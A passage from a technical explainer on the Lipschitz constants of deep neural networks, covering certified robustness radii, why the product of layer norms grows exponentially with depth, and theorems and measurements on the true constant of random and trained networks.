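# How the Lipschitz constant of a deep neural network grows with depth, and the methods for controlling it

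## The Lipschitz constant and the robustness it certifies

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can stretch a change in its input. If the constant is 5, moving any input by a distance of 0.1 in any direction moves the output by at most 0.5. The constant is named after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), who used this kind of bound to work out when a differential equation has exactly one solution. In machine learning it matters mainly because knowing a classifier's constant lets us prove, for each input, that no change within a certain distance can alter the predicted class.

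Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network is intractable in practice, so people use an upper bound. The usual bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which can grow exponentially with depth. The distance within which the network is proven robust shrinks in inverse proportion to the bound, and often becomes too small to be useful.

### Scores and small changes

An image classifier is a function F that takes a list of pixel values and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the analysis can use the scores directly.

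An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input that changes the class the network predicts. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named such altered inputs "adversarial examples". They took correctly classified images and used a numerical optimiser to find the smallest change that would move each one into a chosen wrong class. They found one, hard to see by eye, for every image they tried. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of 0.063 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

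So tests with random noise reveal little about the worst case. Failing to find a harmful perturbation doesn't rule one out either. The Lipschitz constant bounds the worst case directly.

### The constant of a function and of a layer

Write ‖v‖ for the Euclidean length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Lipschitz constant of F is the smallest L such that, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

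‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Any number larger than L also satisfies the inequality, so an upper bound on L is enough for a proof. L always describes the map from images to scores. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, the map from images to classes has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it gives every image the same class, because the predicted class jumps at the boundary between two classes.

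The local Lipschitz constant is the same quantity taken only over inputs in a stated region, such as a ball around one image. It can be far below the global constant. For example, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−t)) has a global constant of 1/4, which is its slope at its steepest point, t = 0, but its local constant between t = 4 and t = 5 is less than 0.018.

For a differentiable function with one output on a convex domain, L equals the largest length of the gradient (strictly, its supremum), as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) state in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. Along the straight line from x to x′, the output changes at each point no faster than the gradient's length there, so the total change is at most the largest gradient length times the distance from x to x′. A short step along the gradient where it is steepest comes arbitrarily close to that rate, so no smaller constant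 works. For a function with several outputs, the matrix of partial derivatives replaces the gradient. At a kink, where no gradient exists, a generalised gradient built from nearby gradients replaces it.

A gradient measured at one point therefore gives only a lower bound on L, and an upper bound needs an argument that covers every point. A valid upper bound can still be loose. For example, Luo and colleagues found that earlier papers had listed the constants of sigmoid and softmax as 1, when the exact values are 1/4 and 1/2.

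A linear layer computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. The difference between two outputs is W(x − x′), because b cancels. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. This factor is the largest singular value of W, called the spectral norm and written ‖W‖. For example, a matrix that triples one coordinate and halves another has spectral norm 3, even though it shrinks changes along the second coordinate. Convolutions are also linear maps, so the same definition applies to them, though their matrices are very large.

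ReLU, the most familiar activation function, replaces each negative number with zero. For any two numbers s and t, the distance between max(0, s) and max(0, t) is at most the distance between s and t. This holds in every coordinate, so ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. Szegedy and colleagues combined this with the constant of a linear layer, ‖W‖, to show that a linear layer followed by ReLU has a constant of at most ‖W‖. The constant may be lower, because ReLU can zero out the direction that W stretches most. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives the product bound on the whole network.

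### From a margin to a certified radius

The margin m of a prediction is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. It measures how much the scores must change before the predicted class does, and L limits how fast they can change as the input moves. Dividing m by L therefore gives a distance the input can move without changing the prediction, up to a factor that needs some care.

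Suppose the network assigns image x to class y, and add a perturbation of length at most ε. Pick any rival class j. Let a be the resulting change in the score of y, and b the change in the score of j. By the definition of L, the whole vector of score changes has length at most Lε. Two entries of a vector cannot be longer than the vector itself, so

a² + b² ≤ (Lε)².

The lead of y over j changes by a − b. Under the limit just stated, the lead shrinks most when the winner falls and the rival rises by equal amounts, Lε/√2 each. The total loss is then 2Lε/√2, which is √2·Lε. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |a − b| ≤ √2·√(a² + b²).) Before the perturbation the lead over every rival was at least m. It therefore stays positive for as long as m > √2·Lε, and solving for ε gives the certified radius:

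r = m / (√2 · L).

The prediction provably stays the same at every distance below r. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) stated the result in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

Take a network with L = 2 that gives an image the scores cat 4.0, dog 2.6 and ship −1.0. The margin is 1.4, so the certified radius is 1.4/(1.414 × 2), or about 0.495. A perturbation of that length can move the score vector by at most 0.99. In the worst case, cat drops by 0.7 and dog rises by 0.7, and the two tie at 3.3. Ship, which starts 5.0 behind cat, stays well below both. If the best available bound on L were 200, the certified radius for the same scores would be 0.005, barely more than one step of brightness in a single colour value of an 8-bit image.

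The divisor is √2 because the Lipschitz constant bounds the change in the whole output vector, so the two scores cannot both change by the maximum amount at once. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, consider classifiers that use a separate network for each class, each with constant 1. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the winning score by ε and raise the rival score by ε, so the divisor is 2 and the guarantee is weaker.

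The factor of √2 can also be reduced by using the last linear layer, where each class has its own row of weights, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. The lead of y over j depends only on the difference between their two rows, so its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖w_y − w_j‖ times the constant of everything before that layer. This bound never exceeds √2 times the bound for the full network (the spectral norm of the last layer times the same earlier constant), and it is lower when the two rows are similar. If the constant for cat minus dog in the example were 2.0 instead of the worst-case 2.83, the radius against dog would rise from 0.495 to 0.7. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a certifier of this kind, which checks one constant for each rival class.

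A local constant also works, because the derivation uses L only for inputs within ε of x. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives the condition that ε times the local constant must be below m/√2. The local constant itself depends on ε, because a larger ball can have a larger constant. One therefore has to choose a ball, bound the constant over it, check the condition and try again with another size. This calculation must also be repeated for every image, whereas a global constant is computed once per network.

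### Why only the ratio counts

Multiplying the weights and biases of the last layer by ten changes the example's scores to 40, 26 and −10, and its margin to 14. The Lipschitz constant also rises tenfold, to 20, so the certified radius is 14/(1.414 × 20), which is still 0.495. The network predicts the same class as before for every image, and its decision boundaries don't move. But the softmax probability of cat rises from about 80% to above 99.999%, so a network's confidence is no guide to its robustness.

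Conversely, dividing the last layer by a million produces a network with a tiny Lipschitz constant and no more robustness than before. A small constant alone therefore doesn't prove that a network is robust. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, but that is true only if the margins are not equally small. They also warned, correctly, that a large upper bound does not prove such examples exist. In the extreme case, a network that gives every image the same scores has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is perfectly stable, but it cannot tell any images apart.

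A large margin by itself doesn't guarantee robustness either. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. A standard 56-layer residual network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network built to have constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, though by the formula above its margin was only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the standard network's. For the standard network's margin to fall by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, its constant L must be at least 10.2/(1.414 × 0.07), or roughly 100.

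Certified robustness therefore requires both controlling L and using a training loss that keeps the margins wide while L is kept small.

### Robust, certified and correct

A network is robust at an input, for a given distance ε, if no perturbation of length up to ε changes its prediction. It is certified robust at that input if someone has proved this, so a network can be robust without being certified. Neither property implies that the prediction is correct, meaning that it matches the true label.

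If the cat in the example is really a dog, the radius of 0.495 is still valid, and every image within that distance will get the same wrong label. Researchers testing a network know the true labels and can discard such cases. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) includes a factor in the radius bound that sets it to zero for misclassified inputs. When the network is in use, the true label is unknown, so the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable.

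The standard score is certified robust accuracy (CRA). CRA at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. At ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy, usually called clean accuracy. CRA never rises as ε grows, so a score means little without its radius. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a CRA of 41.2% at radius 36/255 and 22.4% at radius 1, with a separate model trained for each radius.

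CRA is a lower bound on the share of inputs where the network is both correct and robust, since some robust inputs go uncertified. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the same share, since an attack can miss perturbations that would change the prediction. The gap between the two can be wide. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Li and colleagues report that one of their networks has a clean accuracy of 72.2%, a CRA of 58.3% and an accuracy of 64.1% under PGD, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. The true share for that network is therefore between 58.3% and 64.1%. They ran the same tests on a network by Qian and Wegman, one of those with a separate network per class. Its accuracy under the same attack was 72.1%, but its CRA was only 44.5%. Its true share could be anywhere between those two figures, so it may well be the more robust network, but these results aren't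 enough to establish that.

### What a radius means in pixels

Pixel values between 0 and 1 usually come from 8-bit images, so one step of brightness is 1/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, about 0.14, allows one number to change by 36 steps, 1,296 numbers to change by one step each, or all of them to change by about 0.65 of a step. A radius of 1 allows one number to go from zero to full brightness, or all of them to change by about 4.6 steps.

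Both radii are small in visual terms. Brightening a whole CIFAR-10 image by five steps, which few people would notice, moves it a distance of about 1.09, which is outside a radius of 1. On a larger image, the same radius allows even less change when spread evenly: at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet, a radius of 1 allows two thirds of a step per colour value. Hu and colleagues describe 36/255 as the usual radius in work on Lipschitz methods and 1 as the usual radius for randomised smoothing, a rival method that certifies by majority vote over noisy copies of the input.

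The distance between images also limits the radius that any method can certify. If two images get different predictions, the certified balls around them cannot overlap, so their radii add up to no more than the distance between the images. Wong and colleagues (2018) report in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* that no two digits in MNIST are closer than 3.24, and they tested at a radius of 1.58, about half that distance.

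Much of the wider literature on adversarial examples instead uses a per-pixel limit, which lets every colour value change at once by up to a fixed amount. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022), for instance, attacks CIFAR-10 models at 0.5 in Euclidean distance and at 8/255 per pixel. *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (2024) shows that the margin argument also works for per-pixel limits, with 2 in place of √2. But L must then be the Lipschitz constant for per-pixel distance, which differs from the Euclidean one.

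Euclidean and per-pixel limits allow quite different changes. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36 steps, which a per-pixel limit of 2/255 forbids. That per-pixel limit allows all 3,072 values to change by two steps at once, a change with a Euclidean length of about 0.43, about three times the radius. To cover a per-pixel limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a Euclidean certificate would need a radius of about 1.74.

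The figure of 36/255 comes from a conversion between the two. Wong and colleagues wanted a Euclidean ball with roughly the same volume as the set of changes allowed by a per-pixel limit of 2/255, and used the approximation ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels, and about 63/255 if d is 3,072, the number of colour values.

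Even if the two sets had equal volume, they would barely overlap. *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) proves that the share of one set that lies inside the other, at equal volume, tends to zero as the dimension grows, and estimates it at about 10⁻⁵⁷⁸ for CIFAR's 3,072 dimensions. A certificate at 36/255 therefore does not guarantee robustness up to the per-pixel limit of 2/255 that motivated the choice of 36/255. The largest per-pixel limit it fully covers on CIFAR-10 is about 0.65/255.

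## Why the product of layer norms grows with depth

The product bound is easy to compute, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks.

### The composition rule

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant K_f, and g, which takes the output of f as its input, has constant K_g. For any two inputs x and x′, f gives outputs at most K_f · ‖x − x′‖ apart, and g stretches that distance by at most K_g:

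‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ K_g · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K_g · K_f · ‖x − x′‖.

The constant of the composition is therefore at most K_g · K_f. Applying this once per layer gives the product bound. For a network with D linear layers and ReLU between them, each ReLU contributes a factor of 1, so

L ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_D‖.

The Lipschitz constant of the composition can be smaller than the product of the constants of f and g because the change that g stretches most may not be one that f stretches much. Suppose f triples the first coordinate and halves the second, while g halves the first and triples the second. Each has constant 3, so the product is 9, but their composition multiplies both coordinates by 1.5 and so has constant 1.5.

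*Parseval Networks* (2017), an early paper on constraining layer norms, points out that a network's constant "can grow exponentially with its depth". Concluding that it does requires three premises: the layers' constants multiply, typical layers have constants above one, and the product is close to the true constant. The composition rule proves the first only in the sense that the product is an upper bound. Whether typical layers have constants above one depends on their weights, which anyone can measure. The premise that the product is close to the true constant is much more doubtful, as the example with f and g suggests.

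### Compounding over depth

If every layer has norm c, the product bound for D layers is c to the power D:

| Norm of each layer | 10 layers | 20 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 1.05 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 11.5 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 3,325 | 640 million |

If each layer has a norm of 1.5, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.12 at 10 layers, slightly less than the usual 36/255 (0.14). At 20 layers, the same margin certifies a radius of about 0.002, which is half a step in one colour value.

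A norm of 1.05 per layer is tolerable even over 50 layers, but the margin is small. The 50-layer bound stays below 10 only if the geometric mean of the layer norms is below 1.047.

Norms below one cause the opposite problem. After 50 layers with norm 0.9, the distance between any two inputs has shrunk to at most about 0.5% of what it was, so two images that start 10 apart get score vectors at most about 0.05 apart. The network can hardly distinguish them, and its margins shrink along with its constant. Training also becomes harder, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same matrices, and transposing a matrix doesn't change its norm. When the gradient reaches the input, its length is at most about 0.5% of what it was at the scores. A product below one guarantees this shrinkage, but a product above one doesn't guarantee growth, because the product is only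 an upper bound.

The norm of a single layer means little by itself. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes neither the function the network computes nor the product of the layer norms. The geometric mean of the norms is therefore the quantity that matters.

### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across an image. Each output value is a weighted sum of the input values under the kernel. In the layer's matrix, every row for a given output channel holds the same kernel weights, shifted to a different position, with zeros elsewhere. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of this matrix.

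The matrix of a convolutional layer is too large to handle directly. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid, it has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or more than four billion entries, though a 3 × 3 kernel has only 36,864 weights. Szegedy and colleagues avoided building it by using the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. If the kernel wraps around at the image's edges, the convolution acts on each frequency separately, multiplying the channel values by a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. In this example there are 1,024 of these small matrices, each 64 × 64, and the layer's norm is the largest of their spectral norms.

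Some layers move the kernel Δ pixels at a time instead of one. This makes groups of Δ² frequencies indistinguishable in the output, so each small matrix has Δ² times as many columns. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead of wrapping around. The zero-padded matrix is a block of the wrapped matrix for a slightly larger image, so its norm is at most the norm of that larger matrix.

The Euclidean length of a kernel can understate the norm of its convolution. For example, the one-dimensional kernel (−1, 2, −1) has length about 2.45, but it turns the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1, … into 4, −4, 4, −4, …, so the convolution's norm is 4.

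### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

Szegedy and colleagues used this method on AlexNet and obtained norms of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for its five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for its three fully connected layers. All eight norms are above one, with a geometric mean of about 5.5, and their product is about 793,000. With this product as the Lipschitz bound, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.000009. Certifying a radius of 36/255 would take a margin of about 158,000.

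Even this product is too low to be a strict bound for AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues treated max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, as having constant 1. That is correct if the windows don't overlap, but AlexNet's do, so one pixel can be the largest value in four windows at once. Changing that pixel then changes four outputs equally, which doubles the Euclidean length of the change. AlexNet has three pooling layers, so the strict bound could be up to eight times higher.

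In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2019) multiplied the norms of only the convolutional layers and got 2,510 for another trained copy of AlexNet and 9.67 × 10¹² for GoogLeNet, a deeper network. They counted each of GoogLeNet's nine modules of parallel convolutions as two layers, which gives it 21 layers in all, compared with AlexNet's five. The geometric mean of the norms is then about 4.8 for AlexNet and 4.2 for GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet's layers have slightly lower norms on average, but its bound is almost four billion times larger because it has 16 more of them.

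### Why norms start above one

Layer norms are usually above one even before training. He initialisation, a standard way to choose starting weights for ReLU networks, draws each weight of a layer with n inputs from a Gaussian distribution with variance 2/n. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, apply a theorem about such random matrices: if the entries of an N × n matrix are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its expected spectral norm is at most σ(√N + √n). Large matrices come close to this limit. For a square layer under He initialisation it is

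√(2/n) · 2√n = 2√2 ≈ 2.83.

The product bound for ten such layers is (2√2)¹⁰ = 32,768.

The variance 2/n is chosen to keep signals at a steady size. The matrix makes a typical vector √2 times as long, and ReLU then removes about half of its squared length, so the length stays the same on average. But the spectral norm is the stretch factor in the direction that the matrix stretches most, and it is 2√2, twice the typical factor. The bound therefore grows exponentially with depth even though typical signals don't grow.

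Smaller starting weights don't help. Zhou and Schoellig show that the product bound grows exponentially with depth once σ exceeds 1/(2√n), the value at which a square layer has norm one. Dividing every layer's weights by 2√2 brings He initialisation down to that value. This lowers the bound for ten layers from 32,768 to 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change. The default initialisation for linear layers in the PyTorch software library lies between the two. It gives square layers a norm of about 1.15, so the bound for ten layers is only about 4, but typical signals shrink at every layer.

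The underlying problem is that the singular values of a square Gaussian matrix are spread out, with the smallest near zero. In an orthogonal matrix they all equal one, so it scales every direction equally.

### What training does to the norms

Training usually makes the norms larger. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals modelled on handwritten digits. The product bound grew 66-fold in a network with 256 hidden units and 10-fold in one with 65,536. Each network has two weight matrices, so the norm of each matrix grew on average about 8-fold in the first network and 3-fold in the second.

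Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is one possible reason. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores still lowers this loss, so the weights keep growing. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which doesn't keep falling as the scores grow, so cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation.

Random noise from training on small batches of data may also contribute. Luo and colleagues describe a mathematical model of training in which this noise raises a layer's norm on average, because the spectral norm is a convex function of the weights. If a random step is equally likely to add a matrix E to the weight matrix W or to subtract it, the average of ‖W + E‖ and ‖W − E‖ is at least ‖W‖. The average gradient can push the norm in either direction, and a strong enough downward push outweighs the noise. The product bound therefore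 need not increase irreversibly, contrary to Luo and colleagues' conclusion.

Khromov and Singh also trained networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units each. According to the curves they fitted, doubling the depth multiplied the product bound by about 10 in trained networks, but only by about 1.2 at initialisation. So in these networks nearly all the growth with depth came from training. Five depths are too few to tell exponential growth from a steep power law.

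The random-matrix formula still works fairly well after training. Zhou and Schoellig trained two small networks to approximate a function of two variables. The layer norms were 36 and 7.38 in one network and 197 and 1.92 in the other, giving products of about 266 and 378. The formula's estimates, which use only the spread of the trained weights, were within 13% of all four norms, even though the weights were no longer exactly Gaussian.

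The product of layer norms can stay small during training, at least in shallow networks. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) tracked the product in a small decoder head, the last part of a larger network, after every pass through the training data. The product levelled off at about 1.40 under both training methods tested.

### Activations and normalisation

The product has to include every layer, even those without a weight matrix. For example, Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, at about 1.13, so 50 GELU layers multiply the bound by about 450.

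Normalisation layers can have a much larger effect. During training, batch normalisation divides each feature by a measure of its size across the current batch of images. If the feature is almost zero for the whole batch, this division greatly magnifies small differences. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a network with batch normalisation can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix is orthogonal, which makes the product of the weight norms 1 at any depth.

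Their proof uses two nearly identical batches. Some features are exact linear combinations of others in the first batch, but only approximately so in the second. Repeated normalisation magnifies this difference until the outputs are a fixed distance apart, however close the inputs were. The network has no activation functions, so the growth comes entirely from the interaction between normalisation and the weights. This is a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues tested networks with two features per layer, the specially constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but random pairs of nearby inputs hardly did.

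The result applies to batch normalisation as it works during training. After training, the layer normally divides by fixed numbers stored earlier, so it is a linear map plus a constant shift. One can then multiply its scaling factors into the preceding layer's weights and compute the norm of the result.

### Residual blocks

A residual network consists of blocks that compute x + g(x). The input x passes along a skip connection, and the branch g, usually two or three convolutions, adds a correction. If g has constant K, the triangle inequality gives

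‖x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + K) · ‖x − x′‖.

By the composition rule, a network of D blocks therefore satisfies

L ≤ (1 + K₁) · (1 + K₂) · … · (1 + K_D).

The bound still grows exponentially with depth when the network has skip connections. If every branch has constant 0.5, each block contributes a factor of 1.5, and 50 blocks give the same 640 million as 50 plain layers with norm 1.5. Even a branch that shrinks distances therefore increases the bound, whereas a plain layer with norm 0.5 would halve it. The bound can be far too high because the triangle inequality doesn't account for the branch cancelling part of x. For example, if g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every distance, but its bound is still 1.5.

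For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet, Khromov and Singh report a product bound of about 10²⁷ before training, which they attribute to depth. ResNet50 has 16 blocks, so each block multiplies the bound by about 49 on average. A branch of three convolutions, each with norm about 3.6, would produce that factor.

The product grows with depth because each block doubles the number of routes a signal can take, through either the branch or the skip connection. For three blocks, the formula multiplies out to eight terms, one for each route. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that, for networks without loops, L is at most the sum, over all routes from input to output, of the product of the constants along each route. With D blocks there are 2^D routes. If every branch has constant 1, each route contributes 1, and the bound for 50 blocks is 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵.

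Dividing each branch by the number of blocks removes this growth. A block then computes x + g(x)/D, and if no branch has a constant above K, the bound is

(1 + K/D)^D ≤ e^K,

because 1 + t is never larger than e^t. With K = 1 and 50 blocks, the bound falls from 10¹⁵ to 2.7, and it never exceeds e, however many blocks one adds. Dividing by √D isn't enough: the bound for 50 blocks is then about 745, and it keeps growing with depth.

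The guarantee holds only while K stays fixed, and training can undo the scaling by enlarging the weights in the branches. K is also a product of the layer norms within a branch. Three layers, each with norm 2√2, give K ≈ 22.6, so the bound e^K is almost seven billion. A useful bound therefore requires small norms inside the branches as well as the scaling.

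## Whether the true constant grows as fast as the product bound

When each layer's norm is above one, the product bound grows exponentially with depth, but the true Lipschitz constant can grow much more slowly, or not at all. The gap between the two depends on whether the directions one layer stretches most are mapped onto the directions the next layer stretches most.

### Aligned and misaligned layers

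Suppose a network's first layer multiplies its input by diag(2, 0.5), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and its second layer multiplies by diag(0.5, 2). Each layer has norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Repeating the pair k times gives a product bound of 4^k, while the true constant stays at 1. For ten pairs, or 20 layers, the product bound is 1,048,576. With a margin of 10, that bound certifies a radius of 0.000007, whereas the exact constant would certify 7.1.

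Putting ReLU between the layers doesn't make the bound tighter. Applying ReLU before or after scaling by a positive number gives the same result, so the whole stack is equivalent to applying ReLU once to its input, and its Lipschitz constant is still 1.

If every layer is diag(2, 0.5), on the other hand, 20 layers multiply the first coordinate by 2²⁰, and the product bound is exact.

A fairly small misalignment between layers can stop the true constant from growing exponentially with depth. Suppose each layer rotates its input by a fixed angle and then applies diag(2, 0.5), with no activation function. Rotations preserve length, so each layer has norm 2 and the product bound for 20 layers is 1,048,576 at any angle. At 30 degrees, the true constant grows by a factor of about 1.5 per layer instead of 2. Beyond about 37 degrees, it stops growing exponentially, and at 45 degrees it never exceeds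 3.5 at any depth.

The general condition uses singular vectors. Every matrix W has an input direction v that it stretches most, called its top right singular vector. It sends v to ‖W‖ times an output direction u, its top left singular vector. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on, passing its value through, or off, giving zero. At an input x, the matrix of partial derivatives of a network with D layers is therefore

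W_D · S_{D−1}(x) · W_{D−1} · … · S₁(x) · W₁,

where S_i(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm this matrix takes over all inputs. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, point out that it equals the product bound only if every S_i sends the top left singular vector of W_i to the top right singular vector of W_{i+1}. Zeros can only shorten a vector, so for ReLU the two vectors must be equal up to sign, and every unit where they are nonzero must be on. If a layer stretches several directions equally, a match with any of them is enough.

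Unrelated layers almost never meet this condition. Two random directions in n dimensions have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 1/√n, or 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions. The true constant doesn't fall below the product bound by that factor at every layer, though, because a random matrix stretches many other directions nearly as much as the one it stretches most.

### Theorems on random networks

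He initialisation gives each square layer a norm of about 2.83, so the product bound grows by that factor per layer. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, studied the true constant at initialisation. Their networks have d inputs, H hidden layers of N ReLU units each, and one output. The weights have variance 2/N in the hidden layers and 1 in the last layer. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the constant is proportional to √d, up to a fixed factor. For deeper networks they proved that, with high probability,

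√d/4 ≤ L ≤ C · (3√2)^H · √(ln(eN/(d+1))) · √d,

where C is a fixed number that they don't specify. The lower bound requires symmetric biases and N of at least a fixed multiple of dH², and the upper bound requires N > d + 2. The factor √d comes only from the scaling of the weights, and it disappears under the usual He initialisation. The upper bound grows by a factor of about 4.2 with each hidden layer and the lower bound doesn't grow at all, so these theorems allow both exponential growth and none.

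Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, closed this gap for wide networks without biases. In the version of October 2026 they prove that, with high probability,

c · √(d · ln(eH)) ≤ L ≤ C · √(d · ln(eH))

for fixed positive numbers c and C. Since ln(eH) = 1 + ln H, the square root of this factor is 1 for one hidden layer and only about 2.4 for 100. The same 99 extra layers multiply the product bound by about 5 × 10⁴⁴. The theorem gives the rate of growth but not the constant itself, because c and C are unspecified.

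The constant grows with depth because deeper networks have more distinct gradients. At any single input, the gradient has a length of about √d at any depth. The Lipschitz constant is the largest gradient length over all inputs, and the maximum of many nearly independent values rises with their number. Without biases, scaling an input by a positive number doesn't change the gradient, so we only need to consider inputs of length one, which form a sphere. Moving an input by about 1/H on this sphere changes the gradient noticeably, and roughly H^d points fit on the sphere at that spacing. The maximum of M Gaussian values grows like √(ln M), so setting M = H^d gives √(d · ln H).

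Dirksen and colleagues prove the upper bound by placing a fine grid of points on the sphere and showing that few units switch on or off between any input and the nearest grid point. For the lower bound, they compare the network's outputs at pairs of inputs about 1/H apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drafted the lower-bound proof, and the researchers checked and rewrote it. An earlier version of the paper had a lower bound of order √d, without the logarithm.

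The theorem requires extremely wide layers. For the two-sided result, the width N must be at least a fixed multiple of d · H⁶ · ln(eH), and for the upper bound alone, a fixed multiple of d · H⁴ · ln²(eH). Both multiples are at least 1, so for CIFAR-10 images (d = 3,072) and ten hidden layers, the two-sided result requires at least ten billion units per layer and the upper bound at least 335 million. Even with two hidden layers, the upper bound requires at least about 141,000. These conditions are sufficient for the proof, and narrower networks may well behave the same way, but the theorem doesn't cover any deep image classifier in use.

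With biases, the known upper bound is weaker. For random biases from a fixed symmetric distribution with bounded density and thin tails, Dirksen and colleagues prove that L is at most of order √d · (√H + √(ln N)). The lower bound of order √(d · ln(eH)) still holds for any biases, because a network with biases behaves more and more like the same network without them as its inputs grow. The √H term arises because the proof covers a ball whose radius grows like 3^H, beyond which the biases hardly matter. Nobody has shown whether biases make the constant grow that fast. Even if they do, 100 hidden layers give a factor of about 10, which is still tiny compared with the product bound.

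Less is known for narrow networks. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) calculate how much a random ReLU network stretches one fixed direction at one fixed input. For H layers of n units with Gaussian weights, the logarithm of the squared stretch factor is approximately Gaussian with mean −β/2 and variance β, where β = 5H/n. With 20 layers of 100 units, β is 1, the median stretch is 0.78, and about 95% of networks fall between 0.29 and 2.1. With 100 layers of 100 units, β is 5, the median is 0.29, and about 95% fall between 0.03 and 2.6. The typical stretch therefore shrinks with depth and the spread grows, while the average squared stretch stays at one.

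This result doesn't cover the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest stretch over all inputs and directions. The exponential upper bound by Geuchen and colleagues applies to networks that have more than d + 2 units per layer but are too narrow for the theorem by Dirksen and colleagues. Whether the true constant of these networks also grows exponentially remains open.

All of these theorems describe untrained networks. Evangelidis and Krahmer (2026), in *Width Independent Bounds for the Local Lipschitz Constant of Deep Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to lazy training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values. For smooth activation functions, which exclude ReLU, they prove an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with width. But according to Dirksen and colleagues, the bound grows exponentially with depth.

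### Measurements on trained networks

Ordinary training moves the weights much further, so the evidence for that case comes from measurement. Khromov and Singh used the product bound as an upper bound on the true constant. For a lower bound, they computed the matrix of partial derivatives at every training example and took the largest spectral norm.

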